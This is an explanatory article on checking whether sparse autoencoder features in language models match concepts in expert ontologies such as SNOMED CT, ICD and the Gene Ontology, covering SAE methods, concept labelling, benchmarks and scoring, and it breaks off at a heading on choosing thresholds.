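# Checking whether features learned by language models match expert ontologies

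## Learned features, expert ontologies and what a match between them means

A language model turns each token of text (a word or a piece of one) into a long vector of numbers and updates that vector at every layer. These vectors are called activations. Since about 2023, many researchers have used a technique called dictionary learning to break activations down into thousands of components called features. Many features look like concepts a person would recognise. For example, one is active on legal terms and another on apostrophes. Doctors, biologists and lexicographers have spent decades recording the concepts of their fields in ontologies, which are expert-maintained lists that give each concept an identifier, a name and stated relations to other concepts. Checking whether features match an ontology means testing whether individual features and concepts apply to the same things, then measuring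 how often they do across all the features and the whole ontology.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

Most individual neurons in language models are poor candidates for comparison with a concept because they are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several kinds of input. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of one neuron that fires on city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names.

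The leading explanation is superposition, the storage of more features than there are neurons. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to each other, but if the angles may be slightly off, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with *n*. A network can therefore give each feature its own direction, with some interference, since an active feature makes its neighbours look slightly active too. This interference does little harm as long as features are sparse, meaning each is active on few inputs, because two features that interfere are then rarely active together. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) states the condition as far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features.

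*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this in a very small network that had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so each active feature leaks into its neighbours at about 0.31 of its strength (the cosine of 72 degrees). Five directions cannot all line up with two axes, so the neurons have to be polysemantic.

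Elhage and colleagues added that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Polysemantic neurons also do not prove superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that features can be at right angles to each other without lining up with the neurons. For ontologies, the most relevant part of the theory may be its prediction that rare features are more likely to be in superposition, because most entries in a medical or biological ontology are rare in ordinary text.

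### Sparse autoencoders

If activations are sums of many directions, of which only a few are active at once, one can try to recover the directions from the activations alone. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network with one hidden layer that learns to rebuild activations from a few active features. In its basic form, an encoder computes the features from an activation vector $x$ and a decoder rebuilds the vector from the features:

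$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector $f(x)$ has one entry per feature, usually many more entries than $x$ has. Entry $f_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$, and the feature fires when this number is above zero. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the feature's direction, so the rebuilt vector $\hat{x}$ is a weighted sum of the directions of the firing features, plus a constant. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained SAEs of this kind on small language models by minimising

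$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds up the feature activations, and $\lambda$ sets how much sparsity counts relative to accuracy. An SAE could lower the penalty without becoming sparser by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions, so training usually fixes the length of each direction at one. The loss doesn't use concepts or labels, so if features resemble an expert's categories, it is because those categories happened to help rebuild activations sparsely.

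Later variants differ mostly in how they enforce sparsity. The penalty in the ReLU version above shrinks the activations of features that ought to be strong. TopK SAEs keep the *k* largest activations for each input and set the others to zero, so they need no penalty. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) scaled them up to 16 million features on GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. JumpReLU SAEs, from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) in *Jumping Ahead*, learn a separate threshold for each feature, set activations below it to zero, and penalise the number of active features directly.

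Matryoshka SAEs, described by Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train several nested dictionaries at once. For example, the first few hundred features must reconstruct the input on their own, then the first few thousand, and so on up to the full dictionary. This pushes general meanings into the early features and leaves specific ones to the later features. The design is meant to reduce feature splitting, where several narrow features replace a broad one, and feature absorption, where a general feature fails to activate on cases that a specific one covers (for instance, a feature for female names that doesn't activate on "Lily"). Bussmann and colleagues found less absorption but slightly worse reconstruction. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that nesting does not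 guarantee the same useful features from one training run to the next.

The choice of SAE variant matters for matching because it changes when a feature fires. Whether a feature fires in a ReLU SAE doesn't depend on the other features' scores, but a TopK SAE sets even a fairly high-scoring feature to zero when *k* others score higher on the same input.

Recent evidence also weakens the case for replacing neurons at all. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units in Llama 3.1 8B that accounts for subject-verb agreement, such as "are" after "The parents". Earlier comparisons had used the outputs of the model's feed-forward layers as units, but they used the neurons inside those layers and needed about a hundredth as many. With a better method for ranking the neurons, around 200 of them reproduced the behaviour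 almost completely, which is as compact as the circuits built from SAE features. The result concerns how few units a behaviour needs, and a neuron in a small circuit can still have several meanings, but it makes plain neurons a serious alternative to any dictionary.

### What an ontology holds

Biologists built the Gene Ontology to describe what genes do in the same terms across species and databases, and its documentation describes each part of the ontology. Every concept has an identifier (GO:0005739 for mitochondrion), a name, a written definition with references, and relations to other concepts. Many also have synonyms, which the editors mark as exact, broader than the concept, narrower, or just related. The main relation is *is-a*, which means that whatever falls under the child concept also falls under the parent. *Part-of* is different, since a mitochondrion is part of a cell without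 being a kind of cell. A concept may have several parents. For example, hexose biosynthetic process, the making of six-carbon sugars, is a kind of both hexose metabolic process and monosaccharide biosynthetic process.

The World Health Organization maintains the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) so that countries can count deaths and illnesses in the same categories. Type 2 diabetes has the code 5A11 in the ICD's eleventh revision. CISMeF's *Type 2 diabetes mellitus*, an entry in a French medical catalogue, defines the disease as high blood glucose with insulin resistance and a relative lack of insulin. It also lists many synonyms, including "insulin requiring type 2 diabetes", which is narrower than the concept. The code is E11 in the American version of the tenth revision, and the record at BioPortal, an online repository of biomedical ontologies, includes "diabetes NOS" (not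 otherwise specified) among the synonyms. A clinical note that contains only the word "diabetes" therefore falls under type 2. The same record has four different concept identifiers from the UMLS, a US system that links medical vocabularies to each other.

SNOMED CT covers much of the same ground, but its purpose is to support the capture, retrieval and analysis of clinical information for patient care, according to the Australian Digital Health Agency's *SNOMED CT Starter Guide* (2023). Its concept for type 2 diabetes is 44054006. Find-A-Code's *44054006 diabetes mellitus type 2* lists the concept's parent as diabetes mellitus (73211009) and a finding site as endocrine structure. Nictiz, the Dutch health-data standards body, maps the concept to ICD-10 code E11.9, which is type 2 diabetes *without complications*. The two ontologies therefore don't line up exactly on one of the most common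 diseases, so a model's features can hardly match both.

It is also normal for a concept in SNOMED CT to have several parents. SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT logical model* calls the resulting structure a polyhierarchy. SCIMP's *SNOMEDCT An Introduction*, a set of Scottish training slides, shows why clinicians wanted this. In an older coding scheme, a doctor had to file meningococcal meningitis under either bacterial diseases or inflammatory diseases of the nervous system. SNOMED CT places it under both bacterial meningitis and meningococcal infectious disease.

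WordNet is a lexical database that psychologists and linguists at Princeton began in the 1980s as a model of how people organise word meanings. Each entry is a set of synonyms with a short definition. For example, one entry contains "bank", "banking concern" and "depository financial institution", and its definition describes accepting deposits and lending money. An is-a relation links it to the broader entry for financial institutions. The sloping land beside a river has a separate entry, which also includes the word "bank". WordNet is strictly a kind of dictionary and ICD a classification, but both have the identifiers, names and is-a relations that matching requires.

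### Comparing a feature with a concept

A direction in a vector space and an entry in a list can be compared by the inputs each picks out, since they have little else in common. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) define a concept as the set of inputs to which it applies (philosophers call this its extension) and treat a feature as the set of inputs on which it fires. The two match when these sets align. This definition sets aside the Platonic view, on which a concept exists apart from its instances. Zhang and colleagues justify it by noting that researchers already interpret features by looking at the examples that activate them.

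People have to specify which items belong to a concept's set. The Gene Ontology comes with annotations, which are evidence-backed statements linking a specific gene product to a specific concept. For diagnoses, coders assign ICD codes to patient records. Text rarely comes with such labels, so somebody has to add them.

Call the feature's set $F$ and the concept's set $C$. Three scores measure how well they agree:

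$$\text{precision} = \frac{|F \cap C|}{|F|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|F \cap C|}{|C|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Precision is the share of the feature's firings that occur on inputs where the concept applies, and recall is the share of the concept's inputs that the feature fires on. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high. Suppose a concept applies to 100 of 10,000 tokens, and a feature fires on 80 tokens, including 60 of those 100. Precision is then 0.75, recall is 0.60 and F1 is 0.67.

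AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is computed from the activation values themselves and needs no cut-off. It is the probability that a random input with the concept gets a higher activation than a random input without it, with ties counted as half. A useless feature scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. AUC can be misleadingly high when the concept is rare. If the feature above simply switches on and off, its AUC is 0.80. If it fired wrongly on 990 tokens instead of 20, its AUC would fall only to 0.75, while its precision would fall to 0.06 and its F1 to 0.10.

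Two sets can be related in five ways, which precision and recall together distinguish. The examples in the table compare imaginary features with the concept of type 2 diabetes.

| Feature compared with concept | Precision | Recall | Example: the feature fires on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | high | high | type 2 diabetes and almost nothing else |
| Narrower | high | low | insulin-treated type 2 diabetes only |
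| Broader | low | high | diabetes of every type |
| Overlapping | partial | partial | insulin treatment, whatever the type of diabetes |
| None | near zero | near zero | apostrophes |

Real features seldom fit a row perfectly, so anyone using the scheme has to decide what counts as high. Narrower features are easy to find. Cunningham and colleagues describe one that fires only on apostrophes but misses many of them, because other features fire on the ones in "they'll" and "don't". Precision and recall also depend on which side is treated as the ground truth. Gao and colleagues discuss a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which the explanation "stop" has good recall and poor precision. They scored the explanation as a prediction of the feature. If the feature is instead scored as a detector of the word "stop", precision and recall swap, while F1 stays the same.

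Zhang and colleagues tried the comparison on some of the simplest human concepts, the first letters of tokens. They took 36 SAEs of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. For each letter, they picked the most selective feature that still fired on at least 70% of the letter's tokens. In only 5% of the pairs of SAE and letter did the feature fire on nearly the same set of tokens as the letter covers. Most features were broader. The one for *b*, for example, also fired on "getBean" and "listBox". First letters are very different from medical concepts, but nobody can dispute the labels. The test also showed that the result of comparing sets depends on which inputs are sampled. A rule describing the *b* feature scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but had an F1 of only 0.55 over the whole vocabulary. Similarly, if the patients on metformin in some collection of records are exactly the patients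 with type 2 diabetes, no score computed on those records can separate a feature for the drug from a feature for the disease.

### Where a disagreement can come from

A low score has four possible causes. The model may not draw the ontology's distinction, perhaps because its training text rarely did. The model may draw it but the SAE's dictionary may lose it, through feature splitting or absorption, or because the SAE is too small to include a feature for something rare. The ontology may also be responsible. For example, a feature that fires on type 2 diabetes but not on unspecified diabetes would score lower against ICD's E11, which covers both, though many doctors would also separate the two. Ontologies also change, and the Gene Ontology's editors revise theirs constantly. Finally, the labelled data may be wrong, because an annotator missed a mention or attached a code to a whole document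 when only one sentence concerns the disease. Telling these causes apart takes further experiments on the same feature and concept.

### Uses of the check, and its distance from interpretability

Much of the demand for this matching comes from medicine. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) applies a Matryoshka SAE to MAIRA-2, a model that works with medical images and text. An auditor would want to know whether such a model has a feature for a given finding or relies on something that merely accompanies it. Matching also helps with naming features, since nobody can label millions of them by hand. An ontology's names already have definitions and identifiers, so two laboratories can tell whether they mean the same thing. Features that match nothing are also useful because some may represent concepts that experts have not yet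 written down. *Glyph* (2026) looks for such concepts with a dictionary of 8,192 features over embeddings of clinical data, combining imaging, reports and laboratory results.

How much a match reveals about a feature depends first on how specific the concepts are. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) examines a model that reads patient histories as sequences of clinical tokens instead of prose. At the model's sixth layer, 92.2% of features drew more than half of their activations from a single category. But the categories were as broad as "laboratory", "medication" and "diagnosis", and the average feature fired on about 30 kinds of token. The paper notes that concentration in one category is a weaker property than having a single meaning.

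Even a close match to a fine-grained concept can mislead. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) study image encoders and define interpretability as alignment with human-annotated concepts. But they warn that a feature may track an attribute through the background or through things that often appear with it. To detect this, they change one attribute of an image, such as a bird's belly from plain to striped, and check whether the matched features respond.

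Conversely, a feature can be intelligible without matching any concept in the ontology. Gao and colleagues make a related complaint that tests for expected features require the researcher to know already which features are natural. Zhang and colleagues treat polysemanticity as relative to a vocabulary, so a feature that looks like a jumble against one list of concepts may be a single concept that the list lacks. Their *b* feature is roughly "a *b* near the start of the token", which is easy to understand but would not appear in a list of letters.

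## Choosing an ontology and labelling text with its concepts

Before scoring any feature, a researcher has to choose an ontology and obtain text labelled with its concepts. Which ontology is practical often depends on what labelled text is available, because annotators have covered only a small part of any large ontology.

### What speaks for each ontology

Ontologies vary widely in size. The 2017 release of the UMLS, which combines over 200 vocabularies, has about 3.2 million concepts (Mohan and Li, 2019, *MedMentions*). SNOMED CT had 364,901 active concepts in May 2023 (Davidson, Hardman and colleagues, 2025, *SNOMED CT entity linking challenge*). *DNorm*, a system for linking disease names, used a much smaller list called MEDIC, with 13,339 diseases. A bigger ontology gives a feature more chances of a close match, but it also has more concepts that no feature could tell apart. For example,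 Agrawal, O'Connell and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Benchmarking for Machine Learning of Clinical Entity Extraction*, found one UMLS entry for acute respiratory failure requiring reintubation and another for the same condition "post extubation". The two entries are equivalent because doctors can only put a breathing tube back in after taking one out.

An ontology's purpose matters more than its size. Coders choose ICD codes, which are also used for billing, by weighing information from the whole record. SNOMED CT coding ties concepts to particular stretches of text, as Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) point out in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*. Features fire on particular tokens, so they are easier to compare with SNOMED CT concepts than with ICD codes. SNOMED CT concepts also have defining attributes, such as a finding site, which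 let a program reason about how concepts relate. Most Gene Ontology labels belong to proteins and suit protein language models, and the Swiss-Prot database supplies such labels. For text, Mohan and Li describe CRAFT, a set of 67 full-length articles with labels from nine ontologies, including the Gene Ontology's three branches. WordNet has its own sense-labelled text.

A concept's depth, the number of is-a steps between it and the root, matters little for labelling. Davidson and colleagues expected automatic systems to find deeper concepts harder to recognise, but found only a very weak rank correlation between depth and score (about −0.06). The number of labelled examples correlated more strongly with score (0.25 to 0.29).

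Those examples are scarce. MedMentions, the largest labelled collection of biomedical abstracts described here, covers about 1% of the UMLS. The main SNOMED CT collection covers about 3% of the concepts that its annotators could have used. One advantage of UMLS labels is that each concept links back to its source vocabularies, so a researcher can translate some of the labels in MedMentions into ICD-10, SNOMED CT or the Gene Ontology. The translation isn't always one-to-one, as the four UMLS identifiers in one record for type 2 diabetes showed. SNOMED CT is probably the best starting point for a model of hospital notes, and the UMLS for a model of research papers.

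### From a phrase to a concept

Concept normalization means linking a mention in text to the ontology concept it refers to. In an example from n2c2, a series of shared tasks on clinical text, "heart attack", "MI" and "myocardial infarction" all map to the UMLS identifier C0027051. People can do this by hand with a search tool, as the MedMentions annotators did. Automatic systems usually work in stages. *SNO-PI* (Songsiritat, 2026) describes one such system, which led SNOMED International's public benchmark in October 2026.

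The system first has to find the mentions. SNO-PI collects every phrase that exactly matches a SNOMED CT name, every phrase that annotators labelled in the training notes, and every phrase picked out by a model trained to spot mentions. It deliberately collects too many, and captures 94% to 95% of the annotators' phrases with exactly the right boundaries. Wrong boundaries lead to wrong concepts. For example, Agrawal and colleagues describe two older tools that picked out only "breast" from "breast on the left side" and so linked the phrase to a less specific concept.

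Next, it finds candidate concepts for each phrase. Older methods rewrite the phrase until it matches a name in the ontology. The method in *Annotating and detecting phenotypic information for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease* expands "Type 2 DM" to "Type 2 diabetes mellitus", turns plurals into singulars and swaps in synonyms. SNO-PI instead uses SapBERT, a language model trained to give synonyms similar vectors, and takes the ten concepts whose names have vectors closest to the phrase's. The right concept is among the ten 97% of the time, or 77% of the time for concepts that never occur in the training notes.

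The system then chooses one of the candidates. *Clinical Term Normalization Using Learned Edit Patterns and Subconcept Matching* uses 56 learned rules about the candidates' types. For example, when the candidates were a finding, a health care activity and an organism function, the activity was always correct in the training data. SNO-PI uses language models that read the phrase in context alongside each candidate's official name, two synonyms and its parent. The models assign probabilities, summing to one, to the ten candidates and an eleventh option, "none". The system links the phrase only if the best candidate is more probable than "none" and has a probability of at least 0.5. Most of the remaining error comes from this choice between candidates. In Songsiritat's own tests, choosing perfectly would have raised an earlier version's score from 0.53 to 0.82.

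Some mentions have no matching concept in the ontology. They make up around 30% of the annotations in one set of intensive-care notes, according to *End-to-end pipeline for automated heart failure diagnosis with clinical notes using SNOMED-CT*. Annotators can label such mentions by combining concepts, as the *CUILESS2016* project did for all but 8 of 5,397. The n2c2 annotators had no concept for "percutaneous drains" (drains that go through the skin), so they labelled "percutaneous" and "drains" separately. A feature for percutaneous drains then looks like an overly narrow feature for drains, because the ontology lacks the more specific concept. It is safer to record these mentions as having no concept and leave them out of the scores than to treat them as ordinary text.

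Born and colleagues tested whether general-purpose language models could do the whole labelling job, using Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which their makers have since replaced. When the models had to recall SNOMED CT codes from memory, 11% to 19% of the codes they produced did not exist. A program can easily catch these errors by looking up every code in the current release. Real but wrong codes are more harmful. Even with the exact phrases marked for it, Opus assigned the right concept only 45% of the time.

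Letting the models pick from five retrieved candidates removed nearly all the invented codes, but Opus's F1 fell from 61% to 23%. The retrieval step may have caused much of that drop, because it searched only official names with a general-purpose text encoder, and many of the phrases were abbreviations. Besides the invented codes, 3% to 5% of the codes recalled from memory were real but retired, so anyone labelling text should use a single release of the ontology and check every label against it.

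### The main benchmarks

Several public datasets come with concept labels that people assigned or checked.

| Dataset | Text | Ontology | Labelled mentions | Distinct concepts | Check on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMentions | 4,392 abstracts | UMLS | 352,496 | 34,724 | reviewers accepted 97.3% of a sample |
| NCBI Disease | 793 abstracts | MeSH and OMIM | 6,892 | 790 | 87.5% agreement between annotators |
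| n2c2 2019 | 100 discharge summaries | SNOMED CT and RxNorm (drugs) | 13,609 | 3,792 | an adjudicator settled disagreements |
| SNOMED CT Entity Linking Challenge | 272 discharge summaries | SNOMED CT | 74,808 | 6,624 | agreement of 0.85 between annotators |

BC5CDR, another common choice, has 1,500 abstracts with chemicals and diseases linked to MeSH, the US National Library of Medicine's indexing vocabulary.

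The figures in the last column measure different things. The MedMentions figure estimates the labels' precision, based on two biologists' review of 469 labels in eight abstracts. Mohan and Li did not estimate recall, reasoning that no curator knows the whole UMLS. The 0.85 for the SNOMED CT challenge is a Jaccard score, the number of labels two annotators share divided by the number that either assigned. The meaning of a single label can also differ, as in the *NCBI disease corpus*, which links 91% of its mentions to one disease and the rest to combinations of diseases.

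In the n2c2 track, systems received the phrases and only had to link them to concepts. The best system reached 85.2% accuracy. When Agrawal and colleagues broke the results down, the best accuracy was 95.3% on the 100 most common concepts, 69.3% on concepts absent from the training data, and only 7.0% on the 114 phrases that usually refer to a different concept.

The SNOMED CT challenge is harder because systems must also find the phrases. For each concept, it computes intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of characters that both the system and the annotators link to the concept, divided by the number that either links to it. If the annotators mark "CT head" and the system marks only "CT", the IoU is 2/7. The official score is the average over concepts, so a concept that occurs once counts as much as one that occurs hundreds of times. The winner of the 2024 competition scored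 0.42. On a later hidden set of about 20 notes, SNO-PI scored 0.539 in October 2026, compared with 0.458 for a system built on the 2024 winner's approach. Weighting concepts by frequency raises SNO-PI's score to 0.663.

These averages don't show how good the labels are for each concept, which matters most for checking features. Davidson and colleagues found that scores in the 2024 competition clustered near the top and bottom of the scale. All three winning systems scored above 0.95 on a quarter of the 6,624 concepts and below 0.1 on 1,260 of them. A researcher who labels text automatically can therefore get good labels for many concepts, but should measure label quality for each concept and drop those with bad labels.

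### When one phrase has several concepts

Newman-Griffis, Divita and colleagues (2021), in *Ambiguity in medical concept normalization*, studied how often a phrase in hospital records can refer to more than one concept. They counted a string as ambiguous in a dataset if it occurred more than once and annotators had given it at least two different concepts. Under 15% of the strings in the datasets were ambiguous by this definition, but over 50% were ambiguous in the UMLS. The UMLS figure may be too high, because the UMLS has contained names that only make sense within their source, such as "prostate" for prostatic diseases. Still, the gap suggests that the datasets leave out much of the ambiguity in clinical language.

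The study distinguishes 12 types of ambiguity. Examples from other datasets show some of the range. "Cold" can mean a temperature, an infection or chronic obstructive lung disease. In the n2c2 training notes, "pt" stood for prothrombin time 15 times, physical therapy once and the posterior tibial pulse once. Other terms have closely related meanings. In an example from *Normalizing acronyms and abbreviations to aid patient understanding of clinical texts*, "trach" can mean the operation or the tube.

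Annotators sometimes label the same phrase with different concepts even though its meaning doesn't change. The data files for *Ambiguity in medical concept normalization* mark such strings as "arbitrary". In the SNOMED CT challenge, annotators linked "stable" and a few similar phrases to "patient's condition stable" 206 times and to "symptom not changed" 20 times. All three winning systems scored zero on the second concept, and a language model's features would probably do no better. Annotations differ even more between projects. Newman-Griffis and colleagues found that any two datasets shared between 2% and 36% of their strings, and that 40% of the shared strings had different sets of concepts.

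Ambiguous words can also bias a comparison in favour of worse features. Suppose an automatic labeller marks every "pt" as prothrombin time. A feature that fires on every "pt" will match those labels perfectly, while a feature that fires only when "pt" means prothrombin time will lose recall for not firing on the mislabelled cases. Human labels are therefore worth their cost for abbreviations and other ambiguous words, even if cheaper labels are good enough elsewhere.

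### Tokens, mentions or documents

A label can apply to a token, a mention or a whole document, and the choice can greatly change a feature's score. Suppose a feature fires only on the last word of "type 2 diabetes mellitus", every time the phrase occurs and nowhere else. If each word is one token, the feature finds a quarter of the labelled tokens, so its recall is 0.25 and its F1 is 0.40. If each mention counts once, both are 1. Most language models process text from left to right, so a feature often can't identify a concept until the model has reached the end of the phrase. Counting mentions is fairer to such features, but it requires deciding what counts as a false alarm. If the only negatives are mentions of other concepts, a feature that also fires on "the" isn't penalized for it, so the negatives should include stretches of ordinary text too.

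Document labels are the easiest to get, and ICD codes on hospital notes are the usual example. But a feature needs to fire only once to count as present in a document, so a small error rate per token can become a large one per document. If a feature fires wrongly on one token in a thousand, independently each time, it will fire wrongly at least once in about 24% of abstracts of 268 tokens, the average length in MedMentions, and in about 86% of notes of 2,000 tokens. The usual fix is to set a higher threshold or use the feature's average activation.

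Token and mention labels have the opposite weakness, because words near a mention also carry information about the concept. Noori (2026), in *SNOMED CT Concept Recommendation from Masked Clinical Context*, removed concept mentions from discharge summaries and tried to guess each concept from up to 350 characters on either side. Simple word statistics ranked the right concept in the top ten of 5,317 in a third of cases. A language model can presumably do much better. If one of its features represents diabetes while the model reads "metformin", that will count as an error when only the word "diabetes" is labelled.

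Before picking labels, researchers should decide whether they are looking for a feature that represents a topic, such as vomiting, or one that fires only when the patient has actually vomited. In the SNOMED CT challenge, annotators linked negated findings and family history to the plain concept, so "no vomiting" is labelled as vomiting. A topic feature fits these labels, but a feature that fires only on actual vomiting will seem to have poor recall.

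A concept can also be present without being labelled. Songsiritat found that annotators had labelled "pcp" at every occurrence in 32 notes and at none in 38. Most notes had a single annotator, so this probably reflects personal habit. If a feature fires consistently on "pcp", its firings on the term in those 38 notes would count as false alarms. It would be reasonable to check such notes by hand or leave them out when testing that concept.

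### Adding the ancestors of a labelled concept

Annotators usually pick the most specific concept that fits. The instructions for MedMentions required this and forbade overlapping labels, so a mention of type 2 diabetes is not also labelled with the broader concept, diabetes mellitus. Suppose a text mentions diabetes 100 times, with 60 mentions of type 2, 20 of type 1 and 20 that give no type. Only the last 20 are labelled diabetes mellitus, so a feature that fires on all 100 has a precision of 0.20 for that concept and an F1 of 0.33.

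The remedy is to label each mention with all its concept's ancestors, found by following is-a relations upwards. The feature in the example then scores 1. Part-of relations should not be followed. If a concept has several parents, the labels must include the ancestors on every path.

Ancestor labels are often more reliable than the original labels. SNO-PI sometimes predicted "renal calculus" (kidney stone) where the annotator had chosen "staghorn calculus", a particular kind of kidney stone. This prediction misses the specific concept, but "renal calculus" and all its ancestors are still correct labels. Songsiritat estimated that correctly resolving all such confusions between parent and child would add 0.085 to the system's score, which gives some idea of how common they are.

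Labels near the top of the hierarchy, however, are too broad to be useful. Almost every labelled finding falls under "clinical finding", so any feature that fires on medical text in general would match it. Mohan and Li removed very broad concepts, such as "groups" and "risk", for a similar reason when they prepared a version of MedMentions for document search. Feature matching needs a similar cut, for example by dropping concepts that apply to more than a set share of the mentions. Using ancestor labels also assumes that a general feature should fire on specific cases, which a feature affected by absorption fails to do. Both sets of labels are worth keeping, so that the same feature can be scored with and without the ancestors.

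### Rare concepts

Most concepts in the SNOMED CT challenge have hardly any examples. Noori counted 5,317 concepts in its 204 training notes. Of these, 52.06% appeared in exactly one note and 66.45% in at most two. Of the concepts in the test notes, 31% did not appear in the training notes.

A feature's score is unreliable when it is based on only a handful of examples. If a feature fires on 4 of a concept's 5 mentions, its recall is 0.8, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.28 to 0.99. With 40 of 50 mentions, it runs from 0.66 to 0.90. Even that interval is too narrow if the mentions come from a few notes, because one doctor describing one patient tends to repeat the same words. A feature for some other detail about that patient could then match the concept by accident. Minimum counts should therefore apply to notes or documents as well as mentions.

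There is no standard minimum number of mentions per concept. When building a hierarchy of medical terms for training a model, ByteDance's *MedXIAOHE* (2026) dropped terms that occurred fewer than ten times. Even a lower minimum excludes most of an ontology. Songsiritat found that annotators used 6,595 of about 219,000 eligible concepts, and that 4,788 of the concepts they used occur five times or fewer. Requiring at least six mentions leaves 1,807 concepts, less than 1% of the eligible ones. Coverage should be the share of these testable concepts that have a matching feature. Counting the other 99% as unmatched would make a shortage of labels look like a failure of the model or the SAE.

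More examples of rare concepts could come from a large archive, such as the collection of about 331,000 discharge notes behind the SNOMED CT challenge. It would probably be better to search the archive for a concept's names and have a clinician check the results than to run an automatic labeller over it, because labellers are worst at rare concepts. Davidson and colleagues found that the 2024 systems struggled to detect concepts with fewer than five training examples. Searching by name will miss unusual phrasings, so the measured recall of a feature would apply only to the names used in the search.

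### How label errors limit the score

Because labels contain errors, even a perfect feature will not score 1. Let $C$ be the set of mentions to which a concept really applies and $L$ the set that carries its label. A perfect feature fires exactly on $C$. Scored against the labels, it gets

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|C \cap L|}{|C|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|C \cap L|}{|L|}$$

The first fraction is the recall of the labels, and the second is their precision. Suppose a concept applies to 900 mentions. Annotators label 720 of these and wrongly label 80 others, so the labels have a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.8. The perfect feature fires on all 900 mentions, but only 720 carry the label, so the missing labels lower its measured precision to 0.8. It finds 720 of the 800 labelled mentions, so the wrong labels lower its measured recall to 0.9. Its F1 is about 0.85.

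The same reasoning gives a rough limit on the F1 a feature can reach on existing datasets. An IoU or Jaccard score of $J$ corresponds to an F1 of $2J/(1+J)$, so the annotators' agreement of 0.85 in the SNOMED CT challenge corresponds to an F1 of 0.92. This measures how well one annotator's labels predict another's, and both may make the same mistakes, so the true limit could be higher or lower. The limit is much lower for automatic labels. If a labeller has an IoU of 0.54 on a concept, about SNO-PI's average, a perfect feature would score around 0.70. A measured F1 of 0.65 may look mediocre, but it would be close to the best possible result.

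This limit holds for features that follow the concept, but a feature that makes the same mistakes as the labels can exceed it. For example, if the labeller has marked every "pt" as prothrombin time, the feature that fires on every "pt" exceeds the limit. A score clearly above the limit is therefore a reason to look for a shortcut that the feature and the labels share, usually a particular word.

Estimating the limit requires checking a sample by hand for each concept of interest. Reading labelled mentions gives the labels' precision. Measuring their recall means reading unlabelled text, which takes far longer for a rare concept because most of the text is irrelevant. Language models can help, but they also make mistakes. Born and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to filter automatic labels, and it removed 13% of them. It correctly rejected "he admitted" as a hospital admission, but it also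 tended to reject valid labels in negated phrases such as "no vomiting".

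## Scoring one feature against one concept

Once the text has labels, scoring a feature is mostly counting. The researcher runs the text through the model, records how strongly each feature activates, decides what counts as firing, and compares the firings with the labels. The hard parts are choosing a score and picking the best match from millions of candidates without mistaking a chance match for a real one.

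### The procedure on a small example

Suppose a researcher has divided some medical text into 10,000 spans, each either a labelled mention or a piece of ordinary text of similar length. Two hundred of the spans concern diabetes: 120 are about type 2, 40 are about type 1, and 40 don't specify a type. Feature A fires on 110 of the type 2 spans and on 10 spans unrelated to diabetes.

For type 2 diabetes, 110 of feature A's 120 firings are correct and it finds 110 of the 120 spans, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.92. For diabetes in general, precision is still 0.92, but recall falls to 0.55 (110 of 200) and F1 to 0.69. Feature A is a good match for the narrower concept and a partial match for the broader one. Without ancestor labels, it would score zero for diabetes in general.

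A real dictionary has thousands of features, so it helps to score all the pairs at once. A span usually contains several tokens, and the simplest way to give it one value per feature is to take the highest activation among them. A threshold turns these values into a matrix $B$ of zeros and ones, with a row for each span and a column for each feature. The labels form a similar matrix $Y$ with a column for each concept. Then

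$$N = B^{\top} Y, \qquad F_1(i,j) = \frac{2N_{ij}}{b_i + y_j}$$

where $N_{ij}$ is the number of spans that feature $i$ and concept $j$ share, $b_i$ is the number on which the feature fires, and $y_j$ is the number to which the concept applies. For feature A and type 2 diabetes, this gives 2 × 110 / (120 + 120).

Before computing any scores, the researcher should split the spans into a selection set and a reporting set. The selection set is for choosing thresholds and finding each concept's best feature. The published scores should come only from the reporting set.

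### Choosing a threshold

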